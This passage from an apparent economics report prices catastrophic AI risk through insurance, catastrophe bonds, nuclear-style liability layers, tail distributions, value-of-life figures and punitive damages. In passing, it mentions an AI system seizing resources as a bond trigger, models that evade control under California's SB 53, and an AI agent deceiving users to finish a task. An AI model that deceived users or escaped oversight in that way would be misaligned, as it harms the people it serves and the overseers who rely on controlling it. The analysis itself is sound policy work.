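Insurers rarely publish what they charge for AI cover, but they advertise what they will and won't insure. Leung and colleagues used these public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 pairs. Three people independently judged whether each product covers the threat, excludes it, leaves the matter open or doesn't address it. They found explicit cover in 243 pairs, open questions in 127 and exclusions in 91. For the other 969, they found no public position.

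| Tier | Examples | Price an outsider could study |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly insured | False output, copyright infringement, a model whose accuracy declines | A premium, if the insurer discloses it |
| Possibly covered by older policies | Employees' use of unapproved AI tools, attacks that run up a computing bill | An unknown part of another premium |
| Actively excluded | Many kinds of AI claim under some liability policies | None |
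| Outside conventional insurance | Failure of a model shared by many insurers' customers, deliberate lies about a company's AI | None |

The count of 243 is an upper limit, because the coders accepted marketing language as evidence of cover. An insurer may advertise cover for "hallucinations" but define them narrowly in the contract. One product, Munich Re's aiSure, ties its price to something measurable. On sale since 2018, it pays when a model falls short of an agreed level of performance. The insurer can test the model's performance before selling the policy, but the test covers only one model doing one job.

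Insurers are increasingly excluding AI from standard policies. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. The paper also reproduces a map of 14 kinds of AI risk against eight standard types of business policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. Leung and colleagues found much more cover because they included products designed for AI.

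The exclusions are weak evidence that insurers think AI is very dangerous. AIG obtained permission to use one but says it has no current plans to do so. An insurer might also exclude a 1% risk because it can't distinguish it from a 10% risk. Some of the wording is broad enough to exclude ordinary claims. W. R. Berkley's filing applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, think the worry about insurability is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop as it did for cyber.

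That specialist market is still small. Its policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. As the three-event example showed, a trillion-dollar catastrophe barely affects the price of a policy that size, so these premiums contain little information about the largest losses.

Developers can buy more cover, though it is unclear how much. Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that some people familiar with OpenAI's policy said it covered new AI risks up to $300 million, the limit used in an earlier example. Another person said the limit was much lower. The article doesn't give the premium, so even if the $300 million figure is right, readers can't infer the probability of a loss from it.

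OpenAI had also discussed insuring itself through a captive, but told the newspaper it didn't have one. A captive's premium would reveal even less, because the money moves between two parts of the same company and no outsider has to accept the price.

### Bonds that pay out after an AI disaster

A catastrophe bond passes a risk from a company or insurer, called the sponsor, to investors. The sponsor sets up a separate entity, which takes in, for example, $100 million from investors and holds it in safe assets. The investors receive the interest on those assets plus a yearly payment from the sponsor, called the spread. If a disaster defined in the contract happens before the bond matures, some or all of the $100 million goes to cover the sponsor's losses. Otherwise the investors get all of it back.

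Suppose a $100 million bond has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, and the spread is 5%. Investors receive $5 million a year from the sponsor and expect to lose $1 million. The other $4 million compensates them for the risk of a total loss, for the chance that the 1% estimate is wrong, and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. Reading the 5% spread as a 5% probability of loss would therefore overstate the probability by a factor of five.

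Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that frontier developers sponsor such bonds. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he would benefit if the market grew. They consider three triggers for a payout:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate but could take years.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. This is faster, but someone has to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
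- AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer then shares the cost of its failure with careful ones.

Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. They would also add a surcharge to each developer's payment based on an independent safety index, which does not yet exist.

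The paper assumes an expected loss of 2% of the cover a year and adds four to six times that amount, which brings the annual price to 10% to 14% of the cover. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2% is the paper's own estimate, so the price calculated from it can't be used as evidence for it.

Suppose investors did buy such a bond at 10%. If they wanted twice their expected loss, they would be assuming a 5% yearly chance of losing everything. If they wanted seven times, they would be assuming about 1.4%. Analysts know roughly what multiple investors demand on hurricane bonds because a catastrophe model supplies the expected loss. AI bonds would have no such model, and their price could not substitute for one because analysts would not know the multiple.

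Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't trust the trigger or, as Reti and Weil acknowledge, because they worried that an AI disaster would cut the value of their AI shares at the same time. If losing a dollar in the year of a disaster would hurt an investor three times as much as usual, the investor would price a 1% chance of disaster as if it were 3%.

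Trout and colleagues are skeptical too. They note that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and that somebody has to pay for an expensive risk assessment before a bond can be sold. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

We could learn more from differences between prices than from their level. Suppose two developers sold bonds of the same size on the same day, each with a trigger tied to its own systems, and one paid a spread of 8% and the other 12%. Both spreads would include investors' general unease about AI, so the gap would be some evidence of which developer they trusted less. An industry-wide trigger would remove that information, because every bond would pay out together.

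### Losses beyond the contract

Even a perfectly understood price reflects only the losses the contract covers. In the three-event example, a bond that pays out in full after any AI event costing at least $1 billion would have a 1.01% chance of paying out each year, nearly all of it from the large incident. If the trillion-dollar catastrophe became ten times likelier, the bond's expected loss would rise by about 9%, while the public's expected annual loss would rise from $111 million to $1.011 billion. If the catastrophe cost $10 trillion rather than $1 trillion, the bond's price would not change.

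An investor who believed there was a 1% chance of human extinction each year would have no reason to charge for that risk, because nobody would be left to collect. Low bond spreads would therefore be no evidence that extinction is unlikely. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but hope that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes would help control the risk.

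### Prices for nuclear accidents

American insurers had almost no accident data when they began covering commercial nuclear plants in 1957. They formed pools in which many companies each took a small share of a policy, so no company could lose more than it had chosen to risk. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to carry insurance and capped their liability. Insurers could offer a price without a good estimate of how often reactors would melt down, because they knew the most they could lose. They later refunded part of the premiums if claims stayed low, which corrected some of the overcharging.

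The system now has three layers. Insurers cover the first $500 million or so, the industry collectively pays for about the next $13 billion, and the government backstops the rest.

Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers adjust each plant's premium by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Lower premiums reward operators for improving their plants, and insurers could reward AI developers in the same way without knowing the absolute probability of a disaster.

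The premium is a poor guide to the probability of an accident. A nuclear site with one reactor pays roughly $1 million a year for the $500 million layer, or 0.2% of the limit. If that were the annual chance of an accident that used up the whole policy, the roughly 55 American sites would have one about every nine years. No such accident has happened, and the worst one, Three Mile Island, cost the insurance pools about $71 million. The insurers may have estimated a lower probability, since the premium also covers smaller claims, expenses and refunds, but an outsider could not have worked out their estimate from the price.

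CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator. Thousands of businesses, by contrast, have built the same few AI models into their operations, so it would be hard to certify which losses came from one defect. The objection is weaker for a policy that covers only AI developers, because there are fewer of them than reactor operators.

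### When insurance makes companies more careful

A premium might reduce risk even if nobody can infer a probability from it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains when this is likely. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than customers cause by being less careful once covered.

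Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. For frontier AI, he recommends a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual (owned by its policyholders), to cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. The law would require the developers to buy this cover, and they could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its own parent.

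Today's market meets almost none of these conditions. Several insurers compete, sell small policies, and often exclude catastrophes. Trout says the arrangement he wants is unlikely to arise without government intervention. The existence of an AI insurance market is therefore no reason to think insurers are already making catastrophes less likely.

Evidence from cyber insurance is mixed on whether competing insurers reduce risk. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, and that paying ransoms arguably helped finance the attackers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This is encouraging, but the insured companies may have been more careful to begin with.

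The single mutual insurer that Trout prefers for safety would also be a poor source of probabilities. It would have no competitors' quotes to compare with its own, and its members would be paying into their own fund. They could still learn something from which member paid the most.

### Who would cover the largest losses

The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, also published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), outlines four ways to cover catastrophic AI losses. Frontier developers could form a mutual insurer, like the one that covers nuclear plants' own property. They could sell catastrophe bonds. Legislators could change liability law so that, if one developer went bankrupt after a disaster, the others would pay what it still owed victims. And the government could promise to cover losses above a set amount.

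CSIS describes the version of this plan that most resembles the nuclear system. Private insurers would provide about $500 million, an industry fund would provide an amount in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. The table applies this version to the three-event example, assuming a $20 billion fund and liability for all the harm.

| Layer | Who pays | Expected payment a year |
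|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers | $6 million |
| Next $20 billion | Developers' fund | $7 million |
| Everything above | Government | $98 million |

The government bears about 88% of the expected loss, in the layer with no market price. Private premiums would cover the $6 million layer. Even if those premiums were perfectly accurate, the government would still have to estimate its $98 million with models and expert judgment.

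Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could charge for its promise and require better security and more disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether AI models help people build weapons. No private evaluator could produce these scores, and insurers cannot get the same evidence from past claims or from one another's prices.

They prefer the nuclear system, set up under the Price-Anderson Act, to the federal terrorism program, which they regard as a subsidy. They note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net revenue. But a government that insures rare disasters usually shows a profit until one happens, so that revenue doesn't prove it charged enough.

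CSIS would prepare the federal guarantee now but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. It argues that the guarantee would cost nothing if private insurers cope, because it would never pay out. That is true only in hindsight, because a free guarantee is a subsidy even if it never pays out. In the example, the subsidy would be worth $98 million a year, although the guarantee would almost certainly pay nothing in any given year.

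## Extreme tails, deaths and extinction in dollars

The government's expected payment is $98 million a year if a catastrophe costs exactly $1 trillion. A real one might cost far more, and the average loss would then depend on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

Analysts often model large losses with a Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss, m, and the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is

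(m / x)^α

If the exponent α is 2, losses above $10 billion are a hundred times rarer than losses above $1 billion. If α is 1, they are only ten times rarer. The mean is m plus the area under this curve from m upward:

mean = αm / (α − 1)

When α is 1 or less, that area and the mean are both infinite, which is the problem noted earlier for scenario-based estimates. The table uses a minimum loss of $1 billion.

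| α | Median loss | Loss that 1 event in 100 exceeds | Mean loss | Share of the mean from losses above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $22 billion | $3 billion | 3% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $66 billion | $11 billion | 50% |
| 1.01 | $2.0 billion | $96 billion | $101 billion | 93% |
| 1 | $2.0 billion | $100 billion | Infinite | Not defined |

The typical event is similar in size in every row. But if such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $30 million at an α of 1.5, $110 million at 1.1 and about $1 billion at 1.01.

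Loss records can't distinguish these values. With n losses, the usual estimate of α has a typical error of α/√n. If the true value is 1.1 and an analyst has 100 losses, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.9 and 1.3, so the implied mean could be anywhere from about $4 billion to infinite. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1.01 would take about 600 losses, and 1.01 from 1 about 40,000. Only losses of at least $1 billion count, and AI has so far caused a handful of those at most.

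### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this difficulty can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. He was writing about the climate, but his "dismal theorem" applies to any catastrophe with no known limit on the damage. It has four premises:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people as they get poorer, without limit. Economists measure this with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 2, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth values an extra dollar 100 times as much, and someone whose consumption falls to a thousandth values it a million times as much.
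2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes are spread. The growth of consumption may follow a bell curve, but people have to estimate the width of the curve from a finite number of observations.
3. People start with a prior that doesn't rule out any width, however large.
4. Nothing else they know puts a limit on the damage.

Averaging a bell curve over all the widths consistent with the data produces a Student t distribution, which has a fatter tail. Its tail probabilities fall as a power of the size of the shock, while a bell curve's fall faster than exponentially. More observations make the t distribution's tail fall faster, but with any finite number it remains fatter than a bell curve's.

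Weitzman measures growth on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step toward disaster multiplies the value of an extra dollar by the same factor. For extreme enough disasters, that value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so multiplying the two and summing over all outcomes gives an infinite total. In the model, this total is the rate at which people would give up consumption today for a small, guaranteed increase in the future.

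To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes a floor below which consumption can't fall, and derives it from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. If civilization is worth 100 times a year's consumption, roughly the multiple that studies find for an individual's life, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is worth 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much at the 1% floor as it is today, and about a million times as much at the 0.1% floor. A 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting the floor would therefore add 0.1 to the price of future consumption if the floor is 1%, and 10 if it is 0.1%. The price would otherwise be around 1, so the answer depends mainly on the value of civilization, which nobody knows how to estimate.

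### What Nordhaus and Millner dispute

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus objects that the theorem doesn't include a policy. He points out that if nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they are irrelevant to choosing a policy, however terrible they would be. An AI developer's board could likewise ignore extinction when comparing two safeguards that leave its probability unchanged.

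Other critics noted that even if the first unit of future consumption has an infinite price, society shouldn't sacrifice everything, because the price falls as society sets more aside. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this argument requires a guaranteed way of moving consumption into the future. Real policies only change the odds, and the infinite price can then return.

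Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough. He looked at 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in 188 countries and fitted Pareto tails to the largest falls in output per person. The exponent was 4.22 (± 0.16) for all falls above roughly 15%, but 2.36 (± 0.75) for falls above 70%. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia. The estimated tail therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, even with far more data than exist for AI.

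Nordhaus concluded from an exponent of 3 that the theorem would need relative risk aversion of at least 4, which he thought too high. But his formula applies to the density of outcomes, while his fitted exponents describe the chance of falling below a given level. With exponents of that kind, the theorem needs risk aversion of at least 3, or about 2.4 for the worst disasters. The lower figure is not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses, so the data are less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests.

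The argument over exponents may not matter for AI, because expected welfare can be infinitely bad even without a fat tail. Millner observes that this happens with any positive chance of zero consumption if relative risk aversion is at least 1. Extinction would mean zero consumption, and many experts give it a positive probability (see the section on expert models).

The remaining objection, which Millner thinks succeeds, concerns how bad the worst outcome is. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's first premise, without a floor, society should pay even if the chance of a strike is one in 10^1,000,000. Nobody behaves this way, and it is hard to see why anyone should. If extinction is extremely but not infinitely bad, a small enough chance of it can be ignored.

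Weitzman anticipated this reply. He accepted that a bound removes the infinity, but warned that the result would then depend on where the analyst put the bound. Millner shows that the result need not depend on that choice if an extra dollar has a limited value even to someone with nothing. In his example, the price of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as one parameter rises from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. He adds that a society's total can still be infinite when every member's valuation is finite, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum.

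A cap on dollar losses has a similar effect on the Pareto distribution.

| α | Mean with no cap | Capped at $1 quadrillion | Capped at $80 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.01 | $101 billion | $14 billion | $18 billion |
| 0.8 | Infinite | $75 billion | $186 billion |

At an α of 1.5, the cap makes almost no difference, so an analyst can ignore the argument over where to set it. Raising the cap more than doubles the mean when α is 0.8. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. An analyst can check whether the analysis depends on the cap by recalculating with a much higher one and seeing if the preferred decision changes.

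### The value of a statistical life

The $80 quadrillion cap is a common dollar figure for extinction. It comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided.

Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,420 a year in pay. Among 10,000 such workers, there would be one additional death a year on average, and together they would receive an extra $14.2 million. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life, since none of the workers agreed to die for that sum.

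American agencies use similar figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for the health department. The Environmental Protection Agency recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is nearly $12 million after inflation. According to the Federal Register, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance in February 2026 and returned to a method consistent with other agencies'.

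The EPA no longer uses its figure everywhere. In a January 2026 air pollution rule, it stopped putting dollar values on avoided health harms while it considers other techniques. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the agency did so because the old method conveyed more certainty than was warranted. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the EPA's arguments unsupported.

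Some economists value years of life as well as lives. W. Kip Viscusi estimates that Americans value a year of life at $600,000 to $800,000, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). At his 3% interest rate, 40 remaining years would be worth about $14 million to $18 million, which is consistent with the agencies' figures. But someone with ten years left would count for much less, so the two methods can rank disasters differently if one disaster mainly kills old people.

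### Multiplying by eight billion

If each life is valued at a round $10 million, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times the world's annual output. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $8 trillion a year. Adding this risk to the three-event example would raise the expected annual loss from $111 million to about $8 trillion but leave the 1-in-200 loss at $1 billion. The $30 million safeguard would be worth buying if it reduced the yearly chance of extinction by as little as 1 in 2.7 billion.

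Nobody could pay $80 quadrillion, and the evidence on small risks doesn't show that anyone would want to. In Weitzman's model, a person whose life is worth 100 times a year's consumption would give up about 1% of that consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which matches simple multiplication. To avoid a 1% chance, however, they would give up half a year's consumption, while multiplication gives a full year's. The most they could offer to avoid certain death is 99% of a year's consumption, while multiplication gives 100 years' worth.

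The $8 trillion figure is therefore easier to defend than the $80 quadrillion one. It amounts to $1,000 a person to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, which is close to the wage example above. The same method is less suitable for the 10% or 25% risks that some people assign to AI.

The dollar value of a risk also depends on whether people are paying to avoid it or being paid to accept it. In the same model, the person would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death in exchange for about 1% more consumption, but no amount would compensate for a 1% chance. AI developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them, so compensation seems the fairer measure, and under it a 1% chance of death would have no finite price.

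Another problem is that the $10 million figure applies to Americans. World output per person is about $15,000, compared with about $85,000 in the United States. If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, the world average is about $1.8 million, extinction comes to $14 quadrillion, and the yearly cost falls from $8 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Scaling by income reflects what people can afford, since someone living on $1,000 a year can't spend all of it on safety. But it would also make a disaster in a poor country look cheaper than an identical one in a rich country. American agencies avoid that at home by using one value for everyone. An analyst could do the same for the world, but the result would no longer measure what people would pay.

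Both figures leave out everyone not yet born. Counting a trillion future people at $10 million each would raise the yearly cost of a 1-in-10,000 risk to about $1 quadrillion, several times what the world produces in a year. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that such reasoning goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that democratic governments therefore can't base policy on it. They think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the present generation.

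Adding up lives is also a moral choice. Millner points out that Weitzman's model implicitly measures welfare by the average welfare of living people. On that measure, a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the survivors' lives unchanged would count as no loss. Millner prefers to add up the amount by which each person's welfare exceeds a fixed threshold. Losing half of humanity would then be a great loss, but a smaller one than if all their welfare counted.

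### How much to spend on prevention

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure of less than $100,000 for each person then alive. One of his examples was a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. If the chance of this was one in 10 million each year, the expected cost was $60 million a year, enough to affect the decision whether to run the experiment.

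When nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, Posner proposed calculating the break-even probability, as in the earlier safeguard calculations. If a government spends $300 million a year to prevent extinction by AI, and the money would eliminate the risk, the break-even annual probability is one in 2 million when the loss from extinction is valued at Posner's $600 trillion, and one in 267 million when it is valued at $80 quadrillion. Officials who think the risk is above the break-even probability can't easily defend the budget as sufficient unless they believe more money would achieve nothing.

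Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of American output per person. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the money would eliminate the whole risk.

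His formal model lets spending reduce the risk only partly. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety, then faces a single chance of extinction at the end of the period. At the best level of spending,

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right side is 1.8%.

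The baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. It assumes that spending could remove up to half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. It gives no weight to future generations.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
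| Extinction risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce.

These percentages appear to be too high, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The model seems to include the cost of only one year's spending but the benefit of all ten. When all ten years' costs are included, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, because even the first dollar buys only about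 42 cents of benefit.

Even after the correction, the model's optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the other assumptions stay the same. But nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of money would remove, and the result depends on that as much as on the value of a life. The method can also justify taking risks. In earlier work, Jones found that relatively large risks of extinction could be worth accepting if AI also made people live longer.

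### Weil's punitive damages

A developer has little reason to spend such sums itself, since it couldn't pay for the largest harms and no court could hear the case after an extinction. Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, courts add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Courts would not need to find malice or recklessness.

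In the three-event example, the developer worth $50 billion escapes $95 million of the expected annual loss because it can't pay most of a trillion-dollar judgment. Its two smaller events cause $11 million of expected harm a year. If courts added about $8.60 of punitive damages to each dollar of compensation for those events, a $10 million error would cost the developer about $96 million and a $1 billion incident about $9.6 billion. It could pay either sum, and its own expected annual loss would rise from $16 million to the full $111 million. If courts dropped the punitive damages once the developer eliminated the risk of the trillion-dollar event, eliminating it would save the developer $100 million a year, so it would buy the $30 million safeguard.

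Such awards would be close to the constitutional limit. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be lawful. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen from the same disputed evidence everyone else has.

A developer could also avoid the damages by preventing small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. To address this, Weil would reserve the largest awards for harms whose prevention would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A large award makes sense when an AI agent deceives its users to finish a task, but less sense for an ordinary billing mistake.

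The proposal doesn't work for extinction at the values above. To charge the developer $8 trillion a year through the same two events, courts would have to add about $7 trillion to the damages for a $10 million error. The company would go bankrupt and again leave most of the risk unpaid for.

### Deaths and dollars in official thresholds

Laws and company policies often define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage. California's SB 53 uses the thresholds described in the first section, and also requires the incident to involve an AI model that helps someone make a mass-casualty weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness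 Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

| Source | Deaths | Dollars | Dollars per death, if equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York bill | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $22 million to $450 million |
| Saeri and colleagues' expert survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

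The last column varies by a factor of up to 4,500, which is a good reason not to read it as anyone's value of a life. An event meets each definition if it reaches either the casualty threshold or the dollar threshold, so choosing which events were serious enough to include did not require deciding how much money equals a death. California's threshold also counts a serious injury the same as a death, although agencies value most injuries at a fraction of a death.

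To calculate an expected loss, a board has to add the dollar value of deaths to the property damage, which these thresholds don't do. At $14.2 million a life, an incident with 40 deaths, no other serious injuries and $900 million of property damage costs about $1.5 billion but falls below both of California's limits. An incident with 51 deaths and no property damage costs about $724 million and exceeds the casualty limit.

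## Whether dollar figures distort decisions about rare catastrophes

The last calculation combined 40 deaths and $900 million of property damage into a single loss of $1.5 billion. Some people object to this kind of sum because they think money is the wrong unit for deaths. Others accept the unit but say that a single number hides how little anyone knows. A third group worries that companies count only their own losses.

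One way to separate these complaints is to imagine the same board paper with expected deaths or a 1-to-5 rating instead of dollar figures.

| Complaint | Figure in lives | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Money is the wrong unit | Goes away for deaths, but property damage now has no place in the total | Harder to see, since someone still decides how many deaths rank with how much damage |
| One number hides uncertainty | Remains | Remains, though a rating looks less precise |
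| The number counts the wrong party's loss | Remains if the company counts only people who could sue it | Remains, and readers can't tell whose loss it is |

Only the complaint about the unit is specifically about dollars. In the three-event example, the gap between the company's $16 million and the public's $111 million comes from the limit on what shareholders can lose, and using a different unit would not close it.

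### How jurors react to companies that price lives

In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and the Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly injuring a 13-year-old passenger. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, recounts that the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, though the final award was $3.5 million. The case made a Ford analysis notorious. It put the cost of a safer fuel system at $137.5 million and the benefit at $49.6 million, and it valued each death at $200,000. (The analysis concerned fires after rollovers, not rear collisions.)

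According to Viscusi, Ford based its $200,000 value for a life on what courts typically awarded a victim's family. A court award measures what a death costs the company, so the Pinto is a better example of counting the wrong party's loss than of wrongly measuring loss in dollars. Ford expected the design change to prevent 180 deaths, so any value above about $690,000 a life would have reversed its conclusion that the change wasn't worth the cost.

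A similar General Motors memo from 1973 also valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi recalculates the benefit of preventing the fires at $7 million a life and gets $77 per car.

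Viscusi tested this reaction in two experiments with 489 and 206 people eligible for jury service. In the scenarios below, a carmaker declined to spend $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Participants learned that courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, then said whether they would add punitive damages and how much.

| What the company did | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
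|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, plus an account of how others like it had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

Most participants wanted to punish the company even when it had calculated nothing, so they objected mainly to the missing safeguard. The calculation affected the size of the penalty, which was largest for the company that valued lives most highly. Viscusi suspects that participants treated the $3 million as an anchor, a number they felt they had to exceed.

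Other experiments make anchoring a plausible explanation. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave 353 people a formula for setting damages. Few applied it correctly, and many dropped it when they saw a lawyer's request or press reports of similar awards. This is a practical problem for Weil's proposal in the previous section, which needs courts to work out a charge for a catastrophe that didn't happen. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but the dollar amounts they chose varied erratically. The medians in the table are therefore a rougher guide to people's feelings than the percentages.

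MacCoun argues in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Viscusi's result is unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto. Viscusi's participants filled in a survey, whereas real jurors hear both sides and argue with one another.

Unlike jurors, directors decide before anyone has died and with no particular victim in view. Their professional experience may also help. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did and were less inclined to demand zero risk. But directors have to think about jurors even if they don't reason like them. A GM memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "safety" and "catastrophic" in their reports. Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits is a reasonable explanation for GM's reluctance to discuss safety, though he acknowledges that nobody has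 established the link. An AI developer's lawyers could likewise prefer that no estimate of catastrophic loss exist.

Viscusi proposes a safe harbor to encourage companies to do the analysis. If a company used the government's method and value of life and found that a safeguard's cost exceeded its benefit, the company could show the jury its analysis, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. A company that declined a safeguard its own analysis favored would get no protection. This is sensible for cars, because crash records limit how far a company can understate the risk. But an AI developer could qualify by assuming a low enough probability, which nobody could prove wrong. At one in a million a year, the $30 million safeguard that eliminates the trillion-dollar event would be worth only $1 million.

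### Fines, taboos and very small chances

Some critics worry that putting a price on harm makes people feel free to cause it. Their usual evidence is Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), *A Fine is a Price*, a field study of ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six centers then fined late parents for twelve weeks, while the other four did not. Lateness roughly doubled at the centers with fines, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of a service.

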